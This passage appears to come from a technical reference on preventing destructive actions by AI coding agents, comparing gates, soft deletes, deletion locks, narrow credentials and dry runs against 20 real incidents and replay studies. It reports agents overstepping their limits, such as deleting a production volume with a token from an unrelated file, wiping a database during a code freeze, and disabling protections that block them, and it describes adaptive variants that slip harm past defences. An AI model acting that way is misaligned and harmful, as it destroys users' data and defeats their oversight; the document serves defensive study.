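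Each of these categories has only about 80 tasks, so differences this small could be due to chance. Still, the results give no reason to think CAPER prevents plain deletions better than the best other gate. The text of a command such as `rm -rf data` already shows that it deletes something, so a trial run adds less information, and the gate still has to judge whether the user wants the data deleted.

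On SABER, CAPER also blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks, and the share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. Many of those blocks must have been correct, since every SABER task contains a danger, but there are no harmless versions of the tasks to measure how many were mistaken. The 1.0% false positive rate was measured on harmless tools that did exactly what the user had asked, which are easy to approve once the gate has the evidence.

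CAPER checks only shell commands and leaves direct file edits to the harness. A single trial run can also miss harm that depends on the date or on chance. At Azure DevOps, a clean-up job deleted nothing until a snapshot was old enough. If an agent installed a job like that, a trial run on the first day would show no deletion.

### Commands that reach other systems

CAPER's container has no network access because restoring a snapshot cannot undo anything outside the container. If an agent tries to delete a remote database, the trial run shows only a failed attempt to connect. If the harness allowed the connection, the database would be deleted before the gate could allow or block the action. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such requests to a stand-in that records them and returns a made-up answer. The gate could then check the request, but its effect on the real system would still be unknown.

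*CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that prepares to reverse an action before performing it. Each tool has one part that saves whatever a reversal would need, one that performs the action, and one that can restore the earlier state. For example, before deleting a database, the tool copies the database's structure and contents. A large database could take hours to copy, so this may be practical only for small databases or rare deletions. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so the system delays them until the agents ahead of the requesting agent in its order have finished.

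*Cordon* (2026) likewise holds back effects on outside systems until the whole group of actions passes a check. Waiting is harder when the agent needs the result of one step to plan the next. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent can get a refund on a flight it has put on hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it cannot take back a confirmation email.

Few systems for agents offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

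### YoloFS and changes that wait for the user

YoloFS is a Linux file system that Zhong and colleagues built after studying reports of agents misusing files. An agent's commands appear to change files as usual, but YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the original files unchanged. At the end of the session, the user reviews all the changes and commits or discards them; the agent cannot commit them itself.

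YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a change is unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. Its rules apply to the file's location, so the agent cannot get around them by switching commands.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did not prevent the damage in any of them, though in one it asked the user before going ahead. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it noticed the changes but treated them as part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent treated as normal for a deployment. The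 original files would be kept only if the user rejected the changes.

Wu and colleagues' larger test gave a similar result. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. The user could still have discarded the changes counted here, so the 35.3% in the table is the share of tasks that end in harm if the user accepts everything. The version they tested blocked nothing, so the results leave out the protection from YoloFS's permission prompts.

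The final review is YoloFS's weak point, since people who approve commands without reading them may do the same with a list of changes. But on 112 routine tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was almost the same. The list also shows the actual changes, which users have to guess when asked to approve a command. YoloFS slowed reading and writing by at most 2%, so the main burden is reviewing the changes. Like CAPER, YoloFS cannot hold back a request to a remote service.

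### Soft and delayed deletion

The operator of a remote service can make deletions reversible by using soft deletes, which hide the data immediately but keep it for a set time. This works without anyone judging the command, because mistaken and intended deletions are treated the same way.

A week after an agent deleted PocketOS's production volume, Railway extended the 48-hour window for deletions on its website to deletions by programs (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

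In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab says the website's deletion process already worked well. Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, any of whom can presumably cancel it. But the code published with the article deletes the volume immediately if the caller does not ask for a delay, or if the request lacks the user's identity or a record of the change. Any new route to the deletion code could therefore skip the protection by omitting one of these. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless the caller explicitly asks for an immediate one.

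A soft delete also covers only the operations its designers thought of. In May 2026, a Railway customer accidentally replaced the volume that held a production database. Deleting a volume and wiping it both remove the data, but according to the reply to muckenhammer-create in *Production Data Loss*, a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours and a wiped one could not. Soft deletes usually don't cover overwritten files either, and overwriting was more common than deletion in the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected.

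The length of the window also matters. A volume deleted on a Friday evening would be gone by Sunday evening, before many companies are back at work. After its 2022 outage, Atlassian designed a control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Administrators could ask for the site back during that time. Users would still lose access, but the outage would alert people while the data still exists.

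Such changes can take a long time in a large company. Atlassian promised soft deletes in 2022. By its first progress report, it had designed delayed and soft deletion for sites and products and begun to introduce them. In a later report that looked ahead to 2023, it still called the 14-day delay "upcoming".

Delaying deletion causes problems even when nobody makes a mistake. The operator has to store data that the customer no longer wants, which can conflict with a legal duty to erase it. In one Railway support thread, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not reinstall a program because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. The reply was that customers could not force the deletion.

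Another customer, meirelon, kept repeating a deletion because the volume still appeared in the list, as they later acknowledged in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. An agent could easily make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. The service can reduce this risk by marking the volume as awaiting deletion in its API responses.

### Deletion locks

A deletion lock makes the system refuse to delete an object until someone turns the lock off. AWS offers one for the databases it manages. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the lock applies to requests from programs as well as from the website, so an agent cannot avoid it by switching to the command line. The lock adds one step to each intended deletion.

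Deletion protection is a firm barrier only if the agent's credential cannot turn it off. An error saying the database has deletion protection also shows the agent what to disable, and agents often respond to an error by removing its apparent cause.

People turn locks off as well. In one report that Zhong and colleagues studied, a Cursor user disabled the tool's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A lock that turned itself back on after an hour, or after a single deletion, would reduce this risk.

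A lock on a database also doesn't protect the data inside it from a command that empties a table, and the lock only works if it is on. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* describes a rule that finds databases without the lock. Checking for the lock is easier than judging deletion commands, because the setting is either on or off and there is plenty of time to check it.

### Backups that the same credential cannot delete

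Backups protect against more kinds of loss than soft deletes or locks do, including overwrites and emptied tables. But many services delete an object's backups along with the object. On Amazon Aurora, another AWS database service, deleting a group of databases also deletes its automatic backups unless the customer chose to keep them, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. Snapshots the customer took manually remain.

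Keeping automatic backups helps against a single mistaken command, but a second command can delete them too. AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* describes how to delete these backups for its RDS databases. On the website, a person has to type "delete me" to confirm, while from the command line, one command with the database's identifier is enough. Companies often design confirmations to slow people down, and agents tend to use the interfaces that lack them.

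Railway's customers still need a copy elsewhere. Railway's database guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. It recommends regularly exporting the database to separate storage. According to the guide, only these exports should survive the deletion of a volume or project. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, keeping 14 daily exports of 100 GB each would cost $21 a month, plus transfer costs.

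However, the guide tells the customer to create the storage in the same project as the database. Deleting the project would presumably remove both, and a credential with access to the whole account could reach both. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is safer if the agent has no credentials for it. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes an option between these two. The service keeps backups in a separate vault, so they outlast the volume, and customers can prevent their deletion.

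A separate backup can still be incomplete, out of date or impossible to restore, as GitLab found. Railway's guide advises restoring an export into a temporary database, comparing the number of rows with the original, and noting how long the restoration took. This shows how long an outage would last and how much recent data would be lost. The exercise ends by deleting the temporary database, which in the guide's example is on the same server as the production database. The same command with the production database's name would delete that instead, so a separate test server would be safer.

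### Narrow credentials

A credential that cannot reach production protects it from every command that uses that credential, however the agent words it. Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest credential that will do the job:

| Credential | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access |
| Workspace token | One team's workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project |
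| Login through the browser | The workspaces or projects that the user selects |

Browser logins can also limit what a program may do, with separate levels for viewing, ordinary work and administration. This access expires after an hour unless the program renews it. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents this way because it leaves no long-lived token on the computer for another agent to find. The connection offers only a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" goes too far.

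Narrow credentials take time to set up, and they block legitimate work when they are too narrow. In a support thread, *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a customer wanted to change a program's settings with a project token. Another user replied that the change required a token for the whole workspace. A token created for one small change can then also reach every other project in the workspace. If services let customers choose a token's permitted operations individually, fewer people would need to grant such broad access.

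Old credentials also accumulate. Until November 2026, only the person who created a Railway workspace token could see or cancel it, so a team could not find the tokens of someone who had left. Railway then let workspace administrators do both (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). Regular reviews would help most with forgotten tokens like the one PocketOS's agent found.

The limit works only if every system enforces it. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on Railway in which an internal system accepted a credential meant only for building customers' programs. Atlassian reduced its exposure differently after its outage, by cutting the number of internal services that can delete sites.

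### Limits on number and speed

A limit on how many objects one call may delete, or how many a program may delete per minute, leaves time to stop a mistake. If Atlassian's system had allowed only one site deletion a minute in April 2022, the company would have lost about 75 sites instead of 883, because it took 75 minutes from the start of the script to confirm the cause. But with that limit, a correct deletion of 883 sites would take nearly 15 hours.

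An agent can easily get around a per-call limit by accident, since if it cannot delete 100 objects at once, it may delete them one at a time. The service therefore has to count deletions across calls, preferably across all of a customer's credentials. An agent may also treat the limit as a fault to fix, so the error message should state that the limit is deliberate and name a person who can raise it.

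Such limits don't help when one object contains everything, as PocketOS's volume did. Limiting the amount of data deleted would catch these cases, but large deletions are often routine, as when a company clears out old logs. Setting a minimum for what must remain may work better, as Amazon did for the capacity of each S3 subsystem. A database service could similarly block the deletion of a customer's last copy of some data, though it would need a record of which objects are copies of one another.

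### Dry runs and staged rollout

In a dry run, a program lists what it would change without changing anything. Railway's website similarly holds changes to a project in a list until the user applies them, and Railway's own agent has to use the same list for destructive operations. In May 2026, a customer posted that this agent had wiped a production database (danniel-porto, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's automated support replied that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so the agent had never applied them. If that is right, the list kept the agent from wiping the database.

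A dry run adds a step, and the result takes time to read. It fails if nobody reads the result, or if the system changes before the real run. It also fails if the agent can make the change by another route, such as a direct API call. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume went straight to Railway's API. A dry run protects most reliably when the system accepts only changes it has already listed, and refuses them if anything on the list has changed since.

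The list is also only as accurate as the program's prediction of what it will do. CAPER's trial run avoids this problem by recording what the command actually did. But producing a dry run of a deletion takes a remote service far less work than copying the service's data would take a harness, so a dry run is usually the best evidence available for remote systems.

Staged rollout can limit the damage from deletions as well as from configuration changes. In its 2022 review, Atlassian proposed it for large deletions, along with a tested plan for reversing them. Staged rollout needs a first stage that resembles the rest and a wait long enough for someone to notice a problem. A few minutes may be enough for a busy website, but no practical wait is long enough for archived files that people open once a year. A backup kept for more than a year protects those files better.

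## Which checks would have stopped which incidents

Little evidence compares these checks on the same real incidents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) covers isolation, defences against injected instructions and independent verification, but the only evidence available to it was incident reports and single organisations' accounts. The verdicts in the table below are therefore this reference's own judgement.

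### The method

The table covers 20 incidents from the earlier sections. People or conventional software caused 16 of them, and for these we imagine that an AI agent received the same task and proposed the same action.

Each check is judged on the last action that a person or agent took before the damage. For a job that ran unattended, this is the edit, release or form that set it up, because the later deletion would not pass through a harness. The check can use only facts available at that moment, and it must allow the safe version of the same action. A rule that blocks both the dangerous deletion and the routine one counts as a miss in the table, because a team that needs the routine deletion would have to keep overriding the rule or switch it off.

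The session classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not command output, as in Claude Code. The check on state or effects can look up facts about the target or try the action on a copy. A protection in the system itself also counts as "stops it" if it keeps the damage small or makes it quick to undo.

A check "stops it" if it has the information that distinguishes the dangerous action from a similar safe one and would normally act on that information. It "might stop it" if the result depends on facts missing from the public accounts, or on a person or model noticing a detail that is easy to overlook. All the verdicts assume that the check works properly.

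| Incident | Text rule | Session classifier | Check on state or effects | Protection in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, wrong server | Misses it | Might stop it | Stops it: the server's role | Might stop it: frequent snapshots |
| Atlassian, wrong identifiers | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it: the type of identifier | Stops it: soft delete |
| Amazon S3, too many servers | Misses it | Might stop it | Stops it: the capacity left | Stops it: minimum capacity |
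| GitHub, tests on production | Misses it | Might stop it | Stops it: the configured database | Stops it: no access to production |
| DigitalOcean, tests on production | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it: the database the credentials open | Stops it: test-only credentials |
| Cambridge, restoring over the live site | Misses it | Might stop it | Stops it: the restoration's target | Stops it: test-only credentials |
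| Kyoto, script replaced while running | Misses it | Misses it | Might stop it: whether the script is running | Stops it: backups that keep removed files |
| Cloudflare, February 2026, prefixes removed | Misses it | Misses it | Might stop it: a dry run on live data | Stops it: speed limit |
| Zalando, misspelled field | Misses it | Might stop it | Stops it: a preview of the changes | Stops it: required fields |
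| UniSuper, blank field | Misses it | Misses it | Might stop it: the settings about to apply | Stops it: soft delete |
| Azure DevOps, wrong deletion call | Misses it | Might stop it | Might stop it: a trial with an old snapshot | Stops it: deletion lock |
| DynamoDB, plan deleted while in use | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Might stop it: no deletion of active plans |
| Facebook, backbone disconnected | Might stop it | Misses it | Might stop it: the connections left | Might stop it: automatic reversal |
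| CrowdStrike, faulty file | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it: loading the file in a real sensor | Stops it: staged rollout |
| Google Cloud, faulty policy | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it: loading the policy in one test system | Stops it: staged rollout |
| Cloudflare, November 2025, oversized file | Misses it | Misses it | Might stop it: tracing the affected queries | Stops it: staged rollout |
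| Replit, database deleted during a freeze | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it: whether the database is live | Stops it: separate databases |
| DataTalks.Club, outdated state file | Misses it | Might stop it | Stops it: the list of systems to destroy | Stops it: deletion lock |
| PocketOS, production volume | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it: the volume's environment | Stops it: soft delete |
| Kiro, environment recreated | Misses it | Might stop it | Might stop it: whether customers use it | Might stop it: narrower permissions |

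### GitLab

A text rule against recursive deletion would have caught the command that emptied db1's database directory, but also the correct deletion on db2. GitLab's timeline puts the two deletions within about half an hour of each other, so the engineer would probably have overridden the rule both times.

A session classifier's input would include the task, which was to repair db2. The classifier could detect the mistake if the earlier commands showed that the agent was still connected to db1. If the harness recorded the commands without the machine they ran on, a deletion on db1 would look the same as one on db2, so the verdict is "might stop it".

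A state check that tests whether the server is the primary or the secondary would work better than one that limits the size of the directory to be deleted. PostgreSQL, the database program that GitLab used, can report which role a server has. A size limit would have blocked the mistaken deletion on db1, where the directory held about 300 GB, and by then the directory on db2 should have been nearly empty. But at the time of the first deletion, db2 still held its own copy of the database, presumably of similar size, so the limit would have blocked that correct deletion too. Trying the deletion on a copy would also be less useful than checking the server's role, because it would produce a long list of deleted files whether the deletion was correct or mistaken.

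After the incident, GitLab began taking snapshots hourly instead of daily. Hourly snapshots would have cut the loss from six hours of data to at most one, but the site would still have been down while engineers copied the data back.

### Atlassian

The damaging command differed from the safe one only in its identifiers, and nothing suggests that a site's identifier looked dangerous. The script's mode is a possible exception. In an early statement quoted by iTnews, the chief technology officer said the script ran in the wrong mode, which deleted data permanently. If the command included the mode, a text rule could have blocked it. But the engineers might then have run the same list in the recoverable mode, which would still have taken 883 sites offline, so the verdict remains "misses it".

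The session classifier misses the error because the request itself contained the site identifiers.

A state check would have caught the error by looking up the first identifier, which belonged to a site when the task was to delete an app. The earlier run on 30 sites would have passed because its identifiers did belong to apps. The deletion interface could also have made this check, but Atlassian says it treated its input as correct.

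### Facebook

Facebook already had a tool for auditing commands like the one that disconnected its backbone, but a bug kept the tool from stopping it. The company has not published how the tool evaluated commands. If it compared their wording with a list, a text rule could have stopped this one, but if it calculated their effects on the network, only a check on effects could have. Text rules and effect checks are therefore both rated "might stop it".

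A session classifier would probably not have blocked the command, since it matched the engineer's purpose. Some routers automatically undo a change unless the operator confirms it within a few minutes, so a change that cut off the operator's access would be reversed. Facebook's account is too short to show whether this would have worked for its command.

The other rows are right only if each check works. Facebook's engineers presumably assumed that theirs did, so before the outage they might well have written "stops it" in a table like this one.

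### PocketOS

The agent deleted PocketOS's volume through a request to Railway's API, so a rule against `rm` would have missed it. If the agent sent the request from the shell, a check on shell commands could still have matched the operation's name, `volumeDelete`. But the request contains the same name when a user asks an agent to delete an unwanted staging volume. Only the volume's identifier differs, and it does not show which environment the volume belongs to.

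The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive commands. Hyrax (2026) calls this rule a suggestion rather than a control, because nothing outside the model enforced it.

A session classifier would have had two reasons to block the deletion. The user had asked for routine work in staging, not a deletion, and the agent was using a token from a file unrelated to the task. The search for the token might not have reached the classifier if the harness treated it as a simple lookup, but the deletion request would have. If the user had asked for that volume's deletion by name, the classifier should have allowed it. "Stops it" still means only that the classifier had enough information to block the deletion, since classifiers like this one miss some actions even when they have that information.

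A state check could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to on Railway. The 48-hour recovery period that Railway already offered on its website would have made the deletion reversible. Without it, PocketOS's customers could not work normally for about 30 hours. Railway recovered the data from a separate set of backups, which Hyrax notes the agent could not reach.

### Replays of agent incidents

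A written account of an incident cannot show how often an agent would make the same mistake. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* with ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents rebuild reported incidents as offline simulations. They started with 253 reports and built 108 replications of 96 incidents. Nearly all the replications have a safe twin, a matched control meant to be the same task in the same environment without the hazard that the report blames.

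In the Replit replication, an agent has to repair a search function during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table of executives. They use the production database, which holds 1,206 records, in the incident version and a temporary database in the control. The agent can check its repair by running `make test` in either version, but this wipes the production records only in the incident version, so a rule that looks only at the command's text could not tell the two cases apart.

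Replit's own commands may have been different. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) represents the deletion as a `DROP DATABASE` command, but this is a reconstruction from public reports rather than from a log. Even a command like that can be safe. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems while debugging. In both cases the table was a temporary one that the developer had just created, and the deletion was authorised and harmless.

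Wang and colleagues ran five current models on every replication and used a program to check the final state for harm. The models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. Harm rates varied far more between replications than between models. In the Replit replication, the models wiped the records in about half of the sessions overall, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 repeated sessions.

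The study reports reproducing 89% of the incidents it rebuilt. This includes 39 replications in which none of the five models caused harm at first. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these with the replication unchanged. The other 16 reproduced it only in later rounds, many after changes such as adding more turns or a missing product detail. Versions of the Kiro incident and a Terraform deletion never reproduced, because the public reports say little about what led up to the harmful command. The same gap makes the verdicts on Kiro and DataTalks.Club less certain.

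The replays also suggest that a gate would often have had to look up the hazard itself. Earlier command output had shown the hazard in only 64 of the 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even in those 64, a classifier that receives no command output would have lacked this information.

The user's request sometimes contributed to the harm. Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one thing, and had the model choose again. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. A session classifier reading those requests could easily have classified the harmful step as permitted.

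Agents can also be mistaken about the state of the system. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, treated the failure as a success, and lost the user's files by trying to move them into the nonexistent folder. Moving files into an existing folder is harmless, so a gate would have had to check that the destination existed.

### The defences in the replays

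Wang and colleagues tested some gates, but not the ones in Claude Code or Codex. They skipped the approval prompts when they ran both products on ten replications of destructive actions. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in one replication, where the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals. Copying and deleting are ordinary commands, but checking the copies' contents could have revealed that they were empty.

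For about half of the replications, the study added defences taken from the incident report or from the vendor's fix. It also tested adaptive variants, which try to get the same harm past the defence in another form. Adding up the five models gives these totals:

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
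| Tool checks, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The tool checks did much worse against the variants because some checks matched only the form of an action. In one replication, for example, a user approved an outside tool and its author later changed what it did. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a fingerprint of the tool's description, which the harness compared at every call. Similarly, at DataTalks.Club, the `terraform destroy` command stayed the same while the list of systems it would destroy changed.

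The low rates in the first column probably make the defences look better than they are, since many of the defences came from people who already knew what had gone wrong. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for and never tired of reading prompts, whereas Anthropic's human testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the defences blocked the matched controls, so the nearest substitute is the share of tasks that the agent finished. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence, but the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without. The two groups contained different tasks, so the effect of confirmation is unclear.

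Telling the agent about the hazard also helped. In replications that the models usually got wrong, they caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. The rate fell for every model when a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one session out of 40, and no other model exceeded 62%. Restating the user's rule helped less, with harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. The researchers already knew the hazard when they wrote the hazard notes, but a harness would have to detect it first.

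Squidbrake takes a narrower approach. According to Wang and colleagues, it reruns the commands from 12 reported incidents against its own rules, without asking a model to decide again and without a matched control. This can show that a rule catches a known command, but not that it allows a similar safe one.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replay recorded failures to test the guard rather than the agent. They built six small incidents, including the deletion of a production file. Their system reuses the model's recorded decision but reruns the tool and its guard. In all six incidents, the tests failed without the guard and passed with it, including after a harmless change. They then made 192 small alterations to the guarded tools, and the tests caught every one that let the recorded action through.

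This kind of test could reveal a broken gate like Facebook's before anyone needed the gate. The test is weaker evidence of how good a guard is, because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together, and each recording contains only one dangerous input.

### Verdicts from other studies

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) is much more optimistic. They reviewed 52 incidents involving language models and agents and judged that safeguards outside the model could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in another 11. Their collection is broader than the table and goes back to Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. They also allow several layers of safeguards at once and do not require the safeguards to let normal actions through. Without that requirement, asking a person about every deletion would count as a solution to most accidental deletions,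 provided the person gave the right answer.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines whether an agent's records could prove, after the event, that it had broken a rule. For eight of nine reported incidents, it finds a rule that could have flagged at least part of what happened, if the harness had recorded the right facts. In one of the eight, an agent got the location of a user's home directory wrong and ran `rm -rf` on the home directory itself. The harness could record that the user had approved that exact command, but not which files the user expected it to delete.

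Better records also improved detection in the paper's tests. On three sets of simulated tasks, its rules detected 63.6% of violations from the records agents normally keep. Recording facts such as the user's consent in a fixed format raised this to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4% of runs without a violation. A session classifier might also benefit, since it would not have to infer the user's permission from a conversation, but the paper did not test one.

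### How far the count depends on the incidents

| Check | Stops it | Might stop it | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rule | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Session classifier | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Check on state or effects | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Protection in the system | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In 11 incidents, both a check on state or effects and a protection in the system are rated "stops it". In five others, only the protection gets that rating: Kyoto, UniSuper, Azure DevOps and both Cloudflare outages. GitLab is the only incident where the state check is rated higher than the protection. Nothing would have reliably stopped the DynamoDB, Facebook or Kiro incidents, and the session classifier is never the only reliable check.

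Text rules did poorly partly because of the requirement about safe twins. Without it, rules against recursive deletion, `terraform destroy` and `volumeDelete` would have stopped the incidents at GitLab, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Most of the other rows would stay the same, because running tests, editing a file or leaving a field blank doesn't look destructive. Text rules could also do better on a selection of incidents with more cases like the deleted home directory in Zhong and colleagues' collection.

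The result for protections is also overstated because that column covers many different measures and counts whichever one fits each incident. Separate databases or restricted access account for four of the 16 successes, and soft deletes and staged rollouts for three each. A company that had adopted only one of these measures would have stopped far fewer than 16 incidents. The result for state checks is overstated for a similar reason. Each row relies on checking a different fact, and a designer would have had to choose the right one in advance.

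How well each check appears to perform also depends on the mix of incidents in the table. State checks stop all six incidents in which someone ran a routine operation on the wrong target, but only one of the six in which automation worked out its own target, so they would look weaker in a table with more scheduled jobs. Session classifiers stop two of the four agent incidents and none of the others, so they would look much better in a table of agent incidents alone.

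Of the 72 agent incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that did real harm, 23 involved a wrong target, which state checks handle well. In another 17, the agent went beyond its task or ignored an explicit instruction, and for those the conversation matters more than the system's state. In one case, a user told an assistant only to suggest deletions, but the assistant lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Checking the emails alone would not have shown that the user wanted to keep them. A session classifier could have stopped the deletion, provided the harness had not also removed the instruction from the classifier's input.

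Finally, accidents that a check prevented seldom become public, so any count based on published incidents will underrate the checks that companies already use.

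## Deciding which actions to block, ask about or allow

Built-in protections and checks on a system's state would have stopped most of the 20 incidents, but running every check on every action would be impractical. A team can decide where to use them by comparing the disruption a stop would cause with the loss it might prevent.

### The cost rule

Stop an action when:

chance that it is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of stopping it

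In this section, an action is wrong if the user, knowing all the facts, would not have wanted it. Stopping an action breaks even when the odds that it is wrong equal the cost of the stop divided by the loss the action would cause. The figures below are illustrative and mostly assume that a stop costs $5, which is three minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

| Action | Cost of stopping it | Loss if it is wrong | Stop it if the chance of error exceeds |
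|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of a customer database | $5 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Deleting a database that the team can restore for $200 | $5 | $200 | 1 in 40 |
| The same, if the restoration fails 1% of the time | $5 | About $10,200 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Restarting a service during an outage | $10,000 | $50,000 | 1 in 5 |

The first two deletions could use the same command on the same data, yet their break-even odds differ by a factor of 5,000. A team that adds a soft delete can therefore stop reviewing many of the deletions it covers, provided that restoration works. A 1% chance that restoration fails makes the expected loss about 50 times larger, and GitLab's daily backups had been failing without anyone noticing.

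Teams rarely know the chance of error, because nobody counts the harmless runs, but they only need to judge whether it is above or below the break-even odds. Nobody could be confident that an agent picks the wrong production database less than once in 200,000 deletions, so that action needs a stop. An error in every 40 recoverable deletions would soon become obvious, so a team can judge from experience whether errors are that frequent. Actions with break-even odds between these two are harder to judge.

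The rule assumes that a stop always prevents the loss. If a reviewer catches only some wrong actions, the rule should multiply the loss by the share caught. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the break-even odds for the first deletion become about 1 in 27,000. Asking is still worthwhile, but most of the risk remains.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert that made it hard for clinicians to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. After 57.2% of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, though none were harmed. A gate on an agent could similarly delay a repair during an outage, which is why the last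 row of the table has such a high threshold. Someone on duty should be able to override the gate quickly.

### The effect of rarity

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, five of them dangerous. The gate has a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%, the rates Anthropic measured for its classifier in March 2026.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous calls | About 4 | About 1 |
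| 9,995 harmless calls | About 40 | About 9,955 |

Only about one block in 11 is correct. The gate still saves money if the average dangerous call would do more than about $53 of damage, because 44 blocks at $5 each cost $220.

The gate may still leave too much risk. If each dangerous call it misses costs $1 million, the expected loss is $850,000. A team facing losses that large also needs a protection that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a credential that cannot delete the data.

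If dangerous calls were ten times rarer, the gate would still make about 40 false blocks, but only about one block in 100 would be correct. Users might then switch the gate off, even if the rare correct block prevented far more harm than all the false ones caused.

### How agents handle unclear requests

The chance of error depends partly on how the user words the request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. Unlike the test of auto mode with ambiguous requests, which Zimo Ji also led, this study switched off the approval gates to see what the agents would do by themselves.

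The researchers wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and based each on a real incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. They kept the simulated system and the correct action the same for every wording of a task. A program compared the system before and after each run.

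The wording of the target mattered most. These are the results for runs in which the agent acted:

| How the request identified the target | Did only the intended action | Changed a wrong target | Exceeded the necessary scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a full, unique name | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| By the vaguest description, which fitted several objects | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

The size of the possible damage hardly affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. The harness therefore has to take the size of the possible damage into account.

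Depending on the agent and model, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Across all runs, including those in which it did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. Neither range predicts the error rate in ordinary work, because the tasks were built to test these boundaries and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between precise and vague requests is more useful, and it suggests that naming the exact target is one of the easiest precautions a user can take.

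The harness also affects whether an agent asks the user a question. The same OpenAI model did so in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex may make asking easier by offering a specific tool for it.

In the 500 scenarios that Qu and colleagues used, the choice of harness made an even larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Asking did not seem to reduce task completion, which was 74.8% in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. However, the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which may have inflated its completion rate.

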